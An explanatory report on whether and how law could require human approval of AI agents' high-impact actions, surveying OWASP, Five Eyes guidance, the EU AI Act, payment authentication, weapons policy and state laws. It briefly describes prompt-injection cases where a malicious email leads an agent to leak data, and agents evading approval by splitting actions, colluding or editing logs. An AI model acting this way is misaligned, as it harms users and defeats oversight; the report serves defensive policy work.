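# Human approval of high-impact AI agent actions as a legal requirement

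## What is a human approval gate, and who recommends one?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a request, called a tool call, to do something such as delete a file or send a payment, and ordinary software executes the request. A human approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a person allows or refuses its proposed action.

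Security bodies advise organisations that build or run AI agents to use human approval gates for high-impact actions, meaning those with consequences serious enough that a rule or policy requires approval first. A legislator who wanted to make gates compulsory would need to know how they work and which of an agent's faults they can correct. The advice also leaves open several questions that a law would have to settle.

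### One email, step by step

An employee in a company's purchasing department might ask an AI agent to email a supplier who wants to confirm a delivery date. The agent reads the thread, writes a reply and issues a tool call, which names a function ("send") and gives the recipient's address, the subject line, the text and any attachments. At this point the email is only a proposal in structured data, which a program can inspect before the mail server receives it.

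A program then compares the call with a policy. A simple policy for this assistant would let it read and draft freely but hold every "send" for approval. A finer one might hold only messages that go outside the company or carry attachments. The comparison has to run in code that the model cannot influence. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of security risks for applications built on large language models. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, advises developers to place authorisation in the systems that receive an agent's calls, and not to rely on the model to decide what it may do. It also recommends complete mediation, under which a system checks every request and leaves no route round the check. If the purchasing assistant could also reach the mail server through a general command line, it could send messages without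 passing through a gate on the "send" function.

Some calls will match no rule, so the policy needs a default. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with five partner agencies. The document recommends that agents, by default, stop and pass the matter to a human reviewer whenever the situation is uncertain.

Once the policy holds the call, the agent may continue with other work, but the email remains unsent. Someone also has to decide how long a proposal can wait and what happens if nobody answers. A gate that sends the email after ten minutes without an answer only delays it, because nobody has approved it.

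The employee now sees a description of the proposed action, and its source matters a good deal. The screen could show the recipient's address, the full text and the names of the attachments, all copied from the call, or only a one-line summary written by the agent, such as "Reply to supplier about delivery date." In an attack known as prompt injection, text that a model reads alters its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. For example, hidden instructions in the supplier's message could make the agent attach the company's price list and change the recipient. The employee could notice the strange address only if the screen shows the details from the call.

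*【Day 23】收不回來的動作，誰有權說不？* (beckiefang, 2026), a Taiwanese column for executives, describes an attack scenario from OWASP's separate list of risks for agents, in which a user opens what looks like a preview pane and this triggers an action in an outside system. OWASP recommends blocking every call that uses the network or changes anything while the person is still previewing, and labeling the source and the expected side effects.

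The employee allows or refuses the message, and the mail server receives the call only if the employee allows it. The software records the proposed call, the person who decided, the time and the answer. This record is of little use if the agent can edit it, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a human has reviewed it. The approval also has to cover the exact message that the employee saw. The agencies warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and then keep relying on a stale "allow". Software would have the same weakness if it stored the employee's approval of one message to one address as "this agent may send email".

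### Excessive agency and its three causes

OWASP recommends approval as part of a wider diagnosis. It gives the name "excessive agency" to the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output turn into a damaging action, whatever made the model go wrong. The cause may be an attacker or simply a poor model. OWASP traces the weakness to three faults in how people build and configure the system:

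- Excessive functionality: the agent holds functions that its task does not need. A developer wants an agent to read documents, and picks a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the agent's account on another system carries too many rights. A tool meant to read a database connects under an identity that can also insert, update and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy: the application carries out high-impact actions without any independent check. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents and never asks the user to confirm.

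Human approval addresses only excessive autonomy. OWASP illustrates this with a case similar to the purchasing assistant, in which a personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. Its extension can also send messages, and a malicious email makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by choosing an extension that only reads mail (functionality), connecting to the mail service with read-only rights (permissions), or requiring the user to review every draft and press "send" (autonomy). An hourly limit on sent messages would not prevent the theft, but it would reduce the damage.

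For the summariser, approval is the worst of the available fixes. It takes the user's attention on every message and leaves the agent with a function it never needed. The unnecessary requests also add to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. The purchasing assistant, by contrast, has to send email to do its job, so nobody can remove that function or restrict the assistant to read-only access, and human approval is one of the few controls left. Approval gates are justified when the dangerous action is the agent's purpose. A law that required approval but didn't address functions and permissions would give developers little reason to first remove the ones an agent doesn't need, which is easier and more reliable.

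OWASP's 2025 entry lists eight preventive measures. One is human approval, and most of the others restrict what the agent can access.

In that measure, OWASP tells developers to have a human approve "high-impact actions before they are taken", but it does not define the phrase. Its examples are deleting a user's documents, publishing a social media post on the user's behalf and, in the mailbox case, sending any email. These differ greatly in seriousness. Deleted documents may be gone for good, while the user can take down a post within a minute, though people may already have read it. If sending any email counts as high-impact, it is hard to say which of an office agent's actions would not. Security firms have written their own lists. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security tester's guide to the new edition, proposes confirmation for sending, deleting, paying, deploying code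 and changing permissions.

### What OWASP changed in 2026

In the edition it published in early August, OWASP (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Earlier rankings relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and the vote for three quarters, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described excessive agency as the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

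The new rank is decent evidence that agents with too much power now cause real damage, but much weaker evidence that human approval would prevent it. Most of the ranking is still opinion, and a count of failures by type cannot show how many a human approver would have stopped.

Citadelo found that OWASP's remedies changed little from 2025, with the same three causes and the same recommendation that a human approve high-impact actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* mentions only cuts to tools, functions and permissions in its summary of the advised measures. Two refinements matter for anyone drafting a rule, and beckiefang cites pages of the 2026 text for both. First, OWASP now sets out graded responses to a proposed action: log it, warn about it, block it or escalate it. The purchasing assistant might send a note to a colleague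 with only a log entry, while a message that changes a supplier's bank details would go to a person for approval. Second, OWASP describes limits that make the system stop, slow down or bring in a human when the number of calls to a tool, or the running total of some value, passes a ceiling, even if no single email in the series looks alarming.

Such limits address a known way of evading approval. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats*, a companion resource that advises human checkpoints before irreversible steps, lists "approval-splitting" as a sign that several agents may be colluding. The term suggests dividing one large action into pieces, each too small to need approval.

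In December 2025, OWASP first published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models as actors with tools, memory and downstream consequences. Its older list, for language-model applications, covers models as components of software. The agentic list's entry on tool misuse is more direct about approval than the older list. As beckiefang relays it, a person should confirm any high-impact action, or any that deletes, transfers or publishes, before it runs. OWASP also recommends showing the person a plan or a simulated before-and-after comparison first. Another entry covers the exploitation of people's trust in agents. An agent that writes fluently and sounds expert can lead people to approve its suggestions without checking them, and an attacker can exploit this.

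The column also gives the closest thing to a definition of what needs approval, which it credits to OWASP without naming the document. Actions with mild or recoverable results can proceed automatically, while those with severe or unrecoverable results go to a person. For example, a customer-service agent may refund a purchase as store credit on its own but must wait for approval to pay an outside account. The test is usable, but each business must still judge what "severe" means.

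Some people in the field do not welcome more gates. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs, a software-security firm, that most security professionals who hear the advice to contain damage will just add another approval step. He objects that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. This is a strong argument against approving an agent once, before release, but a weaker one against the gate described here, where an employee judges one finished message at the moment of sending. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth favours putting the effort into permissions, because a developer can make them behave predictably even though the model does not. His argument does apply to approval gates, because a tired employee is also unpredictable.

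### The Five Eyes guidance

Governments also recommend approval gates. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These agencies represent all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

Their advice on human oversight names particular actions. Organisations should insert a checkpoint wherever an error would be costly, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records", and should hold requests to delete logs or audit records until a human has approved them. Network egress means data leaving the organisation's network. Read literally, it takes in every email the purchasing assistant sends to a supplier, which is probably more than the agencies had in mind. They also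 state a general rule, that agents should not execute high-impact actions without prior human approval, and advise organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Like OWASP, they set no threshold. (Singapore has drawn up its own list of checkpoints.)

The agencies say that system designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval and must not delegate that decision to the agent. Otherwise, in the purchasing example, a model that a malicious email had fooled into forwarding the price list could just as easily misjudge the message as routine and send it without approval. But designers and operators have different interests. A vendor may ship the assistant with approval switched on, and a customer who finds the interruptions tiresome may switch it off.

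The agencies consider a human gate insufficient on its own. They suggest requiring several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, and a human's approval as well as the agents' agreement for high-stakes ones. They want organisations to test regularly whether an agent can get round its safeguards, including human review. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to conflict with their instructions for approving high-impact actions. The advice is consistent if the gate serves as a boundary, since the agencies want controls that stop an agent cleared for low-risk work from moving into anything riskier by itself. On this reading, an organisation whose agent constantly requests approval for high-impact actions is using it for unsuitable work.

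### From advice to a legal criterion

None of this guidance is legally binding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that their material is general and is not legal advice. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's glossary, says that neither OWASP list is a compliance framework, although both map onto obligations such as those in the EU's AI Act. Before a court could apply the advice, a legislator would have to specify what triggers the duty, who holds it, what they must do, how compliance is proved and what happens if they don't comply.

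The trigger determines which actions need approval. The term "high-impact" is not enough to define it, because two honest operators could disagree about whether the same email qualifies, and an operator that chooses its own triggers has a reason to choose few.

For the purchasing assistant, the legal duty could fall on the model's developer, the vendor that built the product, the employer that runs it or the employee who approves its actions. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly but let them decide who holds it. A statute has to place the duty on one party or divide it, perhaps by requiring the vendor to build the gate and the employer to staff it.

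In the mailbox case, OWASP asks the user to review each draft and press "send". Software can require the user to press the button, but it can't ensure that they reviewed the draft first. That depends on the person, what the screen showed and how much time they had. A law that requires "approval" without specifying what it involves will therefore ensure only that someone presses the button.

Proof of approval starts with the log, which can show that an employee pressed a button at 10:42 but provides very little evidence of whether the employee had read the message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents produce long, repetitive records from which auditors struggle to extract anything meaningful, and that an attacker who works through a trusted agent's identity leaves entries that look legitimate.

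Acting without the required approval could lead to a fine, liability for the resulting loss, or the action being legally invalid. Invalidity might help with an unauthorised contract, but it doesn't help once a competitor has read a disclosed price list.

A complete rule for the purchasing assistant might prohibit an employer from letting an email agent send a message outside the company until an employee with the power to refuse it has seen the recipient, the text and the attachments. It would also require the employer to keep a record of each decision for two years and to pay for any loss that results from a message sent without such a decision. Each of these requirements goes beyond what OWASP or the six agencies have specified.

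The rule is a duty on those who run agents. It applies to the assistant as an agent and sets out when the assistant must stop. Lawmakers could also use approval as a classification test, to decide whether a system is a tool in a person's hands or an autonomous agent, and so which body of law applies. Wording for such a test already exists. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agentic AI as able to plan and act "without requiring human intervention", and contrast it with generative AI, whose output is intended for people to use or act on. They mean this as an explanation, and go on to recommend approval gates inside agents. If a statute used the same words, a vendor could argue that an assistant that cannot send anything without a click is not an agent.

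If the law makes approval a duty, a missing approval is a breach, and the employer is responsible for that one email. If the law instead uses approval to classify products, a missing approval changes the legal status of the whole product. That fits badly with how people use these products, because the purchasing assistant may ask before it sends an email but file, label and archive without asking, and the employee can turn the question off in the settings at any time. A vendor that can leave a regulated category by adding a confirmation button will also add the simplest one that qualifies. A duty can lead to simple buttons too, but the employer remains subject to the law and has to account for the actions that went through.

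## Which laws already make a person approve a machine's action?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a person to approve an AI agent's high-impact actions in general. China has issued guidelines under which an agent's user keeps the final decision, but they are government policy and not a statute. The laws nearest to a general requirement each cover one field, such as payments or facial recognition. They differ in what triggers the duty and in whether the person acts before or after the machine:

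| Rule | Trigger | When the person acts | Does it cover agents' actions? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Use of a high-risk AI system | At any time while the system runs | Only in high-risk uses | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | A remote biometric identification | After the match, before anyone acts on it | No, only identifications of people | Applies from December 2027 |
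| EU payment authentication | A payer starts an electronic payment | Before the payment | Yes, but only payments and account access | In force |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Development or fielding of an autonomous weapon | Before fielding, not before each strike | Only weapons | Department policy |
| China's guidelines on agents | Use of an AI agent | The user keeps the final decision | Yes | Government policy |
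| Colorado SB26-189 | An automated decision that goes against a consumer | Afterwards, on request | No, only decisions about people | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and its article on human oversight applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III lists these purposes, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a machine.

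The purchasing assistant that writes to suppliers fits neither description, however much damage its emails could do. Article 14 would apply if the same company used an agent to screen job applicants, or if an agent served as a safety component in an electricity supply, so the article is not limited to decisions about people.

The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able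 to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal because a machine made it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

None of these requires a person to approve an action before it happens. A provider could meet them all with a system that acts immediately, shows what it has done and lets a person stop it. That would be enough for an agent that ranks job applications, because a recruiter can reorder the list before anyone is rejected. If the agent sends the rejections itself, the recruiter can stop it only after the first letters have gone out.

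Still, a provider may choose an approval gate as its oversight measure, and the proportionality rule could require it to. If a system is highly autonomous and its errors are permanent, a regulator could argue that only prior approval is proportionate to the risk. The article supports that argument but does not settle it, and no authority has yet had to apply the article.

### Two people to confirm a match

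Article 14(5) is much closer to an approval requirement. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. When the system reports a match, the deployer may not act or make any decision based on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed the match.

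Somebody must confirm the match after the system produces it and before the deployer can act on it, so the approval comes before any consequence for the person on camera. Under the general duty, by contrast, the system's output can take effect unless somebody intervenes.

Recital 73 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, bases the stricter rule on the "significant consequences for persons" of an incorrect match, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the recital, the two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic entry in the system's log may be enough to record their separate verifications. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. If they may, the second person could do little more than agree with the first.

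The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where double verification is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, so this exception could cover many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm. Article 5 of the Act has applied since February 2025. It generally requires police to get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority before they use real-time identification in public places, but the authorisation covers the operation rather than each match.

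Article 14(5) is a useful drafting example for a legislator who wants to require human approval of agents' actions. It names one kind of output, sets how many people must approve it and what qualities they need, and prohibits any reliance on it until they have confirmed it. It can be this exact because that kind of output is narrow.

Neither part of Article 14 applies yet. High-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July, and National Law Review reports that it moved the Annex III obligations to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI inside regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page shows the same two dates for human oversight. The two-person rule follows the earlier date because remote biometric identification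 is an Annex III use. A grace period also exempts most systems that are on the market before the relevant date, unless the provider later significantly changes their design.

### How European payment law ties an approval to one payment

Payment law has the most developed duty to approve individual actions. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks and other payment service providers to apply strong customer authentication when a customer accesses their payment account online, starts an electronic payment or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. The customer approves a payment before the money moves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details.

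The customer must supply at least two of three kinds of element: something only they know, such as a password; something they possess, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The elements must be independent, so that stealing one does not compromise the others. Together they generate an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once.

Authentication alone proves only who is approving. For remote payments, the regulation adds dynamic linking, which ties the authentication code to a specific amount and payee. The provider must make the payer aware of both, and changing either one invalidates the code. If an employee approves €240 to a supplier and a manipulated agent then raises the sum to €2,400 or substitutes another account, the bank must reject the payment.

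The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering throughout the process. The payer therefore sees the amount and payee that the bank will act on, and does not have to rely on an agent's summary of them.

One approval may cover a batch of payments. The code must then match the total and the specified payees, but the regulation does not mention the amount each payee receives. On that wording, an employee could approve €9,000 for three suppliers, and an agent could then change how the money was divided among them without invalidating the code. To prevent this, a rule that allowed batch approval of agents' actions would have to tie the approval to the details of each action.

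Payment law also specifies who has the duty and what happens if they fail to meet it, which security guidance leaves open. The duty falls on the payment service provider, not the customer or the software maker. Under PSD2, if the payer's provider does not require strong authentication, the payer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. This gives banks a financial reason to require authentication, apart from any fine.

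### Small payments and cumulative caps

If every bus fare and coffee needed two-factor approval, people would approve without looking, or stop using the service. The regulation therefore includes exemptions that providers may choose to apply.

A provider can let a remote payment of up to €30 go through without strong authentication if the payer's previous remote payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100, or number no more than five. The current payment doesn't count towards either limit. Under the money limit, unapproved payments can therefore add up to €130 at most, but there could be 101 of them if each is for €1. Under the number limit, there can be no more than six, worth up to €180 in all. Contactless payments in shops have similar rules, with a limit of €50 for each payment and a running limit of €150 or five payments.

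These caps limit approval-splitting in practice. An agent paying €3,000 in instalments of €30 would need the payer's approval again after a handful of them. But each provider can count only the payments it handles, so an agent with access to accounts at five banks would have five separate allowances.

Other exemptions have no running limit. The payer can add a supplier to a list of trusted payees with one strong authentication, and later payments to that supplier need none. Recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee need approval only when the payer sets up or changes the series. Transport fares and parking fees paid at unattended machines are exempt, and so are transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank.

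A provider may also skip authentication when its own software rates a remote payment as low-risk. The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment must not exceed a reference rate, and the amount must stay under a threshold. A real-time check must find none of six warning signs, including abnormal spending, signs of malware and a payee in a high-risk location. Auditors must examine the method and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. The provider loses the exemption if too much fraud gets through.

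The most important exemption for business agents covers dedicated corporate payment processes. A provider need not apply strong authentication to such a process if the authorities are satisfied that it is at least as secure as PSD2 requires. A purchasing agent could therefore pay invoices through an exempt process without a person approving any of them, unless the company's own rules require approval.

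The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the agreed text of the EU's next payments law. Its recitals cite a European Commission evaluation that found strong authentication "highly successful in reducing fraud". They also describe how criminals adapted by increasingly persuading customers to make the payment themselves, instead of stealing their credentials. Some fraudsters take control of the whole process of consent and authentication. The legislators concluded that refunds could no longer be limited to unauthorised payments.

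This is strong evidence that a legal approval requirement can work against impostors on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence that it can work when an authorized person approves the wrong thing. An agent that had chosen a fraudulent supplier would show the employee the correct amount and payee, and the employee's approval would be valid in every technical respect.

### When an agent makes the payment

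Payment law has no separate regime for AI agents. *Agentic Payments*, a March 2026 briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that payments by agents in the EU remain subject to PSD2 and its authentication rules. Ashurst, another law firm, considers strong authentication necessary when an agent starts a payment on a payer's behalf or sets up a mandate that lets a merchant collect payments later.

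Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book a holiday in Argentina below a certain price and to pay with the card that earns the most rewards. The user cannot yet give a dynamically linked approval, because there is no payee or exact amount to link it to. The agent finds both later, but it cannot supply the user's fingerprint and should not have the user's PIN. Unless an exemption applies, the user has to come back at the checkout and approve the payment. The law therefore already requires human approval for many purchases by agents, although nobody wrote it with agents in mind.

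Firms are looking for ways to avoid that interruption. Freshfields describes tokens, limited in time and scope, that an agent presents as proof that the user authenticated earlier. It also describes prepaid "AI wallets", which let an agent spend up to a budget without approval for each purchase. Some services still ask the customer to confirm the agent's choice.

A token of this kind shows that the user authenticated on Monday, but not that they agreed to the airline and fare the agent found on Thursday, which dynamic linking is meant to establish. Freshfields notes that no current UK or EU rule explicitly provides for authentication by anything other than a human, and suggests that firms may need guidance from regulators. The wallet is easier to defend because the user approves the sum put into it and cannot lose more than that, although payments out of it probably still need an exemption.

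The new EU payments law keeps the same approach. Under the text that the Council of the European Union circulated in April 2026, a provider must apply strong authentication when a payer orders an electronic payment. If the order is remote, the authentication must be dynamically linked to a specific amount and payee. The articles on authentication do not mention AI agents, so an agent that orders a payment on the payer's behalf seems to need the payer's approval, as it does now.

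The text is more permissive about payments that someone other than the payer starts. A merchant-initiated payment is exempt if it happens "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". The payer authenticates once, when setting up the mandate remotely with the payment provider's involvement. A new article extends similar treatment to recurring bank transfers, including those of varying amounts. The payer and payee must have agreed on the frequency and the amounts, or on the circumstances in which the amounts can change, and the payer must have authenticated that arrangement.

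Companies that sell shopping agents will have an incentive to use this route, because nobody has to interrupt the user at the checkout if a merchant collects the money under a mandate. It is unclear whether an agent's decision to buy counts as "involvement of the payer". If it does, each purchase needs approval; otherwise, an agent could make repeated purchases under one old mandate. The recitals favour the stricter reading, since they warn against unjustified reliance on exemptions and describe abuse of the merchant-initiated category in particular.

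The EU had not formally adopted the text when the law firm HSF Kramer described it. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so not before 2028.

Britain kept the PSD2 rules after leaving the EU but is considering changing them. In a July 2026 consultation, the UK government wrote that its payment regulations predate AI and "may not fully facilitate" the use of AI agents. It asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The government also wants the country to lead the world in payments by agents, which makes it more likely to relax approval of each payment than to extend it.

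It is also unclear, according to Ashurst, who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its mandate or misinterprets an instruction. Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might borrow from the rules for customers tricked into paying fraudsters. In most such cases, the sending provider must reimburse the consumer up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving providers split the cost equally. A similar rule for agents would give payment firms good reason to require approval even where the law did not.

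### Weapons

Military rules cover a machine's actions as well as its decisions about people, but they mostly require approval at an earlier stage. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding.

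The officials therefore approve a type of weapon and the conditions for its use, not a particular attack. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against missile attacks too fast or numerous for a person to handle one by one. The directive is also department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

US policy on nuclear weapons comes closer to requiring a person to approve a single action. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to employ nuclear weapons. The provision makes no exception for when a fast response is needed, but it is a statement of policy and sets no approval procedure or penalty.

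The United States may also have an understanding with China. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" could mean that an officer approves each target or that an officer supervises a system that chooses targets itself.

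### China's guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines on AI agents, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. The guidelines are unusual because they address AI agents in general, rather than one use of AI or decisions about individuals.

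According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, China's guidelines give users the final say over decisions and let them see what the agent does. Sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. The guidelines also set a target of 70 percent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027.

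Ultimate decision-making power could mean that an agent must ask before it acts, or that the user may cancel an order afterwards or switch the agent off. The second reading is closer to the general duty in Article 14. The two readings lead to much the same result for a refundable purchase, but only the first helps when an agent is about to delete an archive.

The document also has limited legal force. Its official title, in the translation published by Sinocism (2026), is "Implementation Opinions", a form Chinese ministries use to set policy and guide later rules, although City News Service calls it a set of regulations. The mandatory standards for high-risk sectors could turn parts of it into binding duties. Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon Law, lists AI agents among the subjects of three Chinese regulatory developments in July 2026, and describes a shift from broad principles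 to detailed, risk-based rules. If China adopts a binding approval requirement, it will probably appear first in the high-risk sectors.

### US state laws and bills

Colorado recently replaced the best-known state law on automated decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, such as whether to grant a loan.

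Colorado's law requires human review only after a machine's decision, and only if the consumer asks. If a bank's system turns down a loan application, the bank must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected and request a meaningful human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Later review is a reasonable remedy for a refused loan, because the bank can still grant it.

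Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* would not cover most of the actions for which security agencies recommend approval, because it defines the technology it regulates by its role in decisions "concerning an individual". An agent that wipes a company's production database has made no such decision, and neither has a purchasing assistant that sends a price list to a competitor. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is also limited to decisions about individuals.

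Colorado also uses human review to decide which products its law covers. The law excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. This gives vendors a reason to say that their products only prepare material for a person, whatever that person does with it.

California has a stricter model for health insurance. Since January 2025, its Senate Bill 1120 has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not software, to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must decide before the patient is affected. Favourable decisions don't need a person, so an insurer can still let software approve a routine scan. A rule for agents could similarly require approval for a deletion but not for a backup.

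Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar California bill, Senate Bill 7, in October 2025. It would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to examine its output together with other relevant information. Like Colorado's law, the bill dealt with decisions about people.

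US states that have legislated on what software does by itself have not required human approval. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court, as a defense, that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still let its agent act without approval.

Contract law can bind a company to a machine's action that no person approved. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can initiate an action without review by an individual. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. If the purchasing assistant orders 10,000 parts from a supplier's automated sales system, the company is not released from the order merely because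 no person approved it. A state that wanted to make unapproved actions legally invalid would have to amend this rule and decide whether the supplier, who could not see whether anyone had approved the order, should bear the loss.

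## How could a rule define a high-impact action?

A law that makes people approve an AI agent's high-impact actions has to tell the operator, before the agent acts, which actions those are. Existing texts draw lines of this kind in five ways:

- A list of action types: IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests approval for sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data, among other actions.
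- A number: SB 53, California's law on developers of the most powerful AI models, covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.
- An effect on people: Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-21, defines "high-impact AI" by its effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety, or access to housing and credit.
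- A general standard: the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse, in the summary by TechInformed, a technology news site.
- Delegation: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a security control that requires two people to approve certain commands. Each organisation decides which commands, according to the copy in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*.

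Four actions by a company's agent show how the methods differ. The agent buys a $40 keyboard. It pushes code, which means uploading changes to a shared store called a repository, and the repository may be private or open to the public. It emails 5,000 customers. Finally, it changes its own permissions by giving itself access to the payroll folder. If each text served as the trigger for approval, these would be the results:

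| Method | $40 purchase | Code push | Email to 5,000 customers | Change to own permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List (IMDA's irreversible actions) | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Number (SB 53) | No | No | No | No |
| Effect (M-25-21) | No | If it exposes private data | Depends on the message | Probably not |
| Standard (Australian Signals Directorate) | Probably not | Depends on the repository | Probably | Probably |
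| Delegation (NIST) | Operator decides | Operator decides | Operator decides | Operator decides |

SB 53 also contains a good test for any such definition. California's Department of Technology reviews some of the law's terms each year and must consider whether developers can know in advance if a definition covers them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether an outsider can verify the answer.

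### Lists of actions

IMDA asks organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve, and suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may trigger liability
- irreversible actions, for which it gives deletions, communications and payments as examples
- atypical behaviour, as when an agent opens a database outside its work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median
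- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

A programmer could turn only the list of irreversible actions directly into code, and even then people can disagree about which actions are irreversible. "High-stakes" is a general standard with examples. To detect atypical behaviour, the operator first needs a record of normal behaviour.

The word "payments" covers the $40 keyboard, which hardly anyone would call high-impact. "Communications" covers the email to 5,000 customers, but also a two-word reply to a colleague. The examples omit the code push and the permission change. A drafter could add them and put a size limit on the others, but each addition would reflect what agents do when the rule is written.

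Lists go out of date when agents get new ways to act. IMDA describes computer-use agents, which click, type and scroll in a browser as a person would and don't need a named function for each task. For such an agent, clicking "Next page" and clicking "Delete account" are the same kind of tool call, so a list of functions can't distinguish them. To handle gaps, IMDA proposes denying by default any new action for which the organisation has no approval policy. An outdated list then blocks some harmless actions, but it doesn't allow dangerous ones that nobody anticipated.

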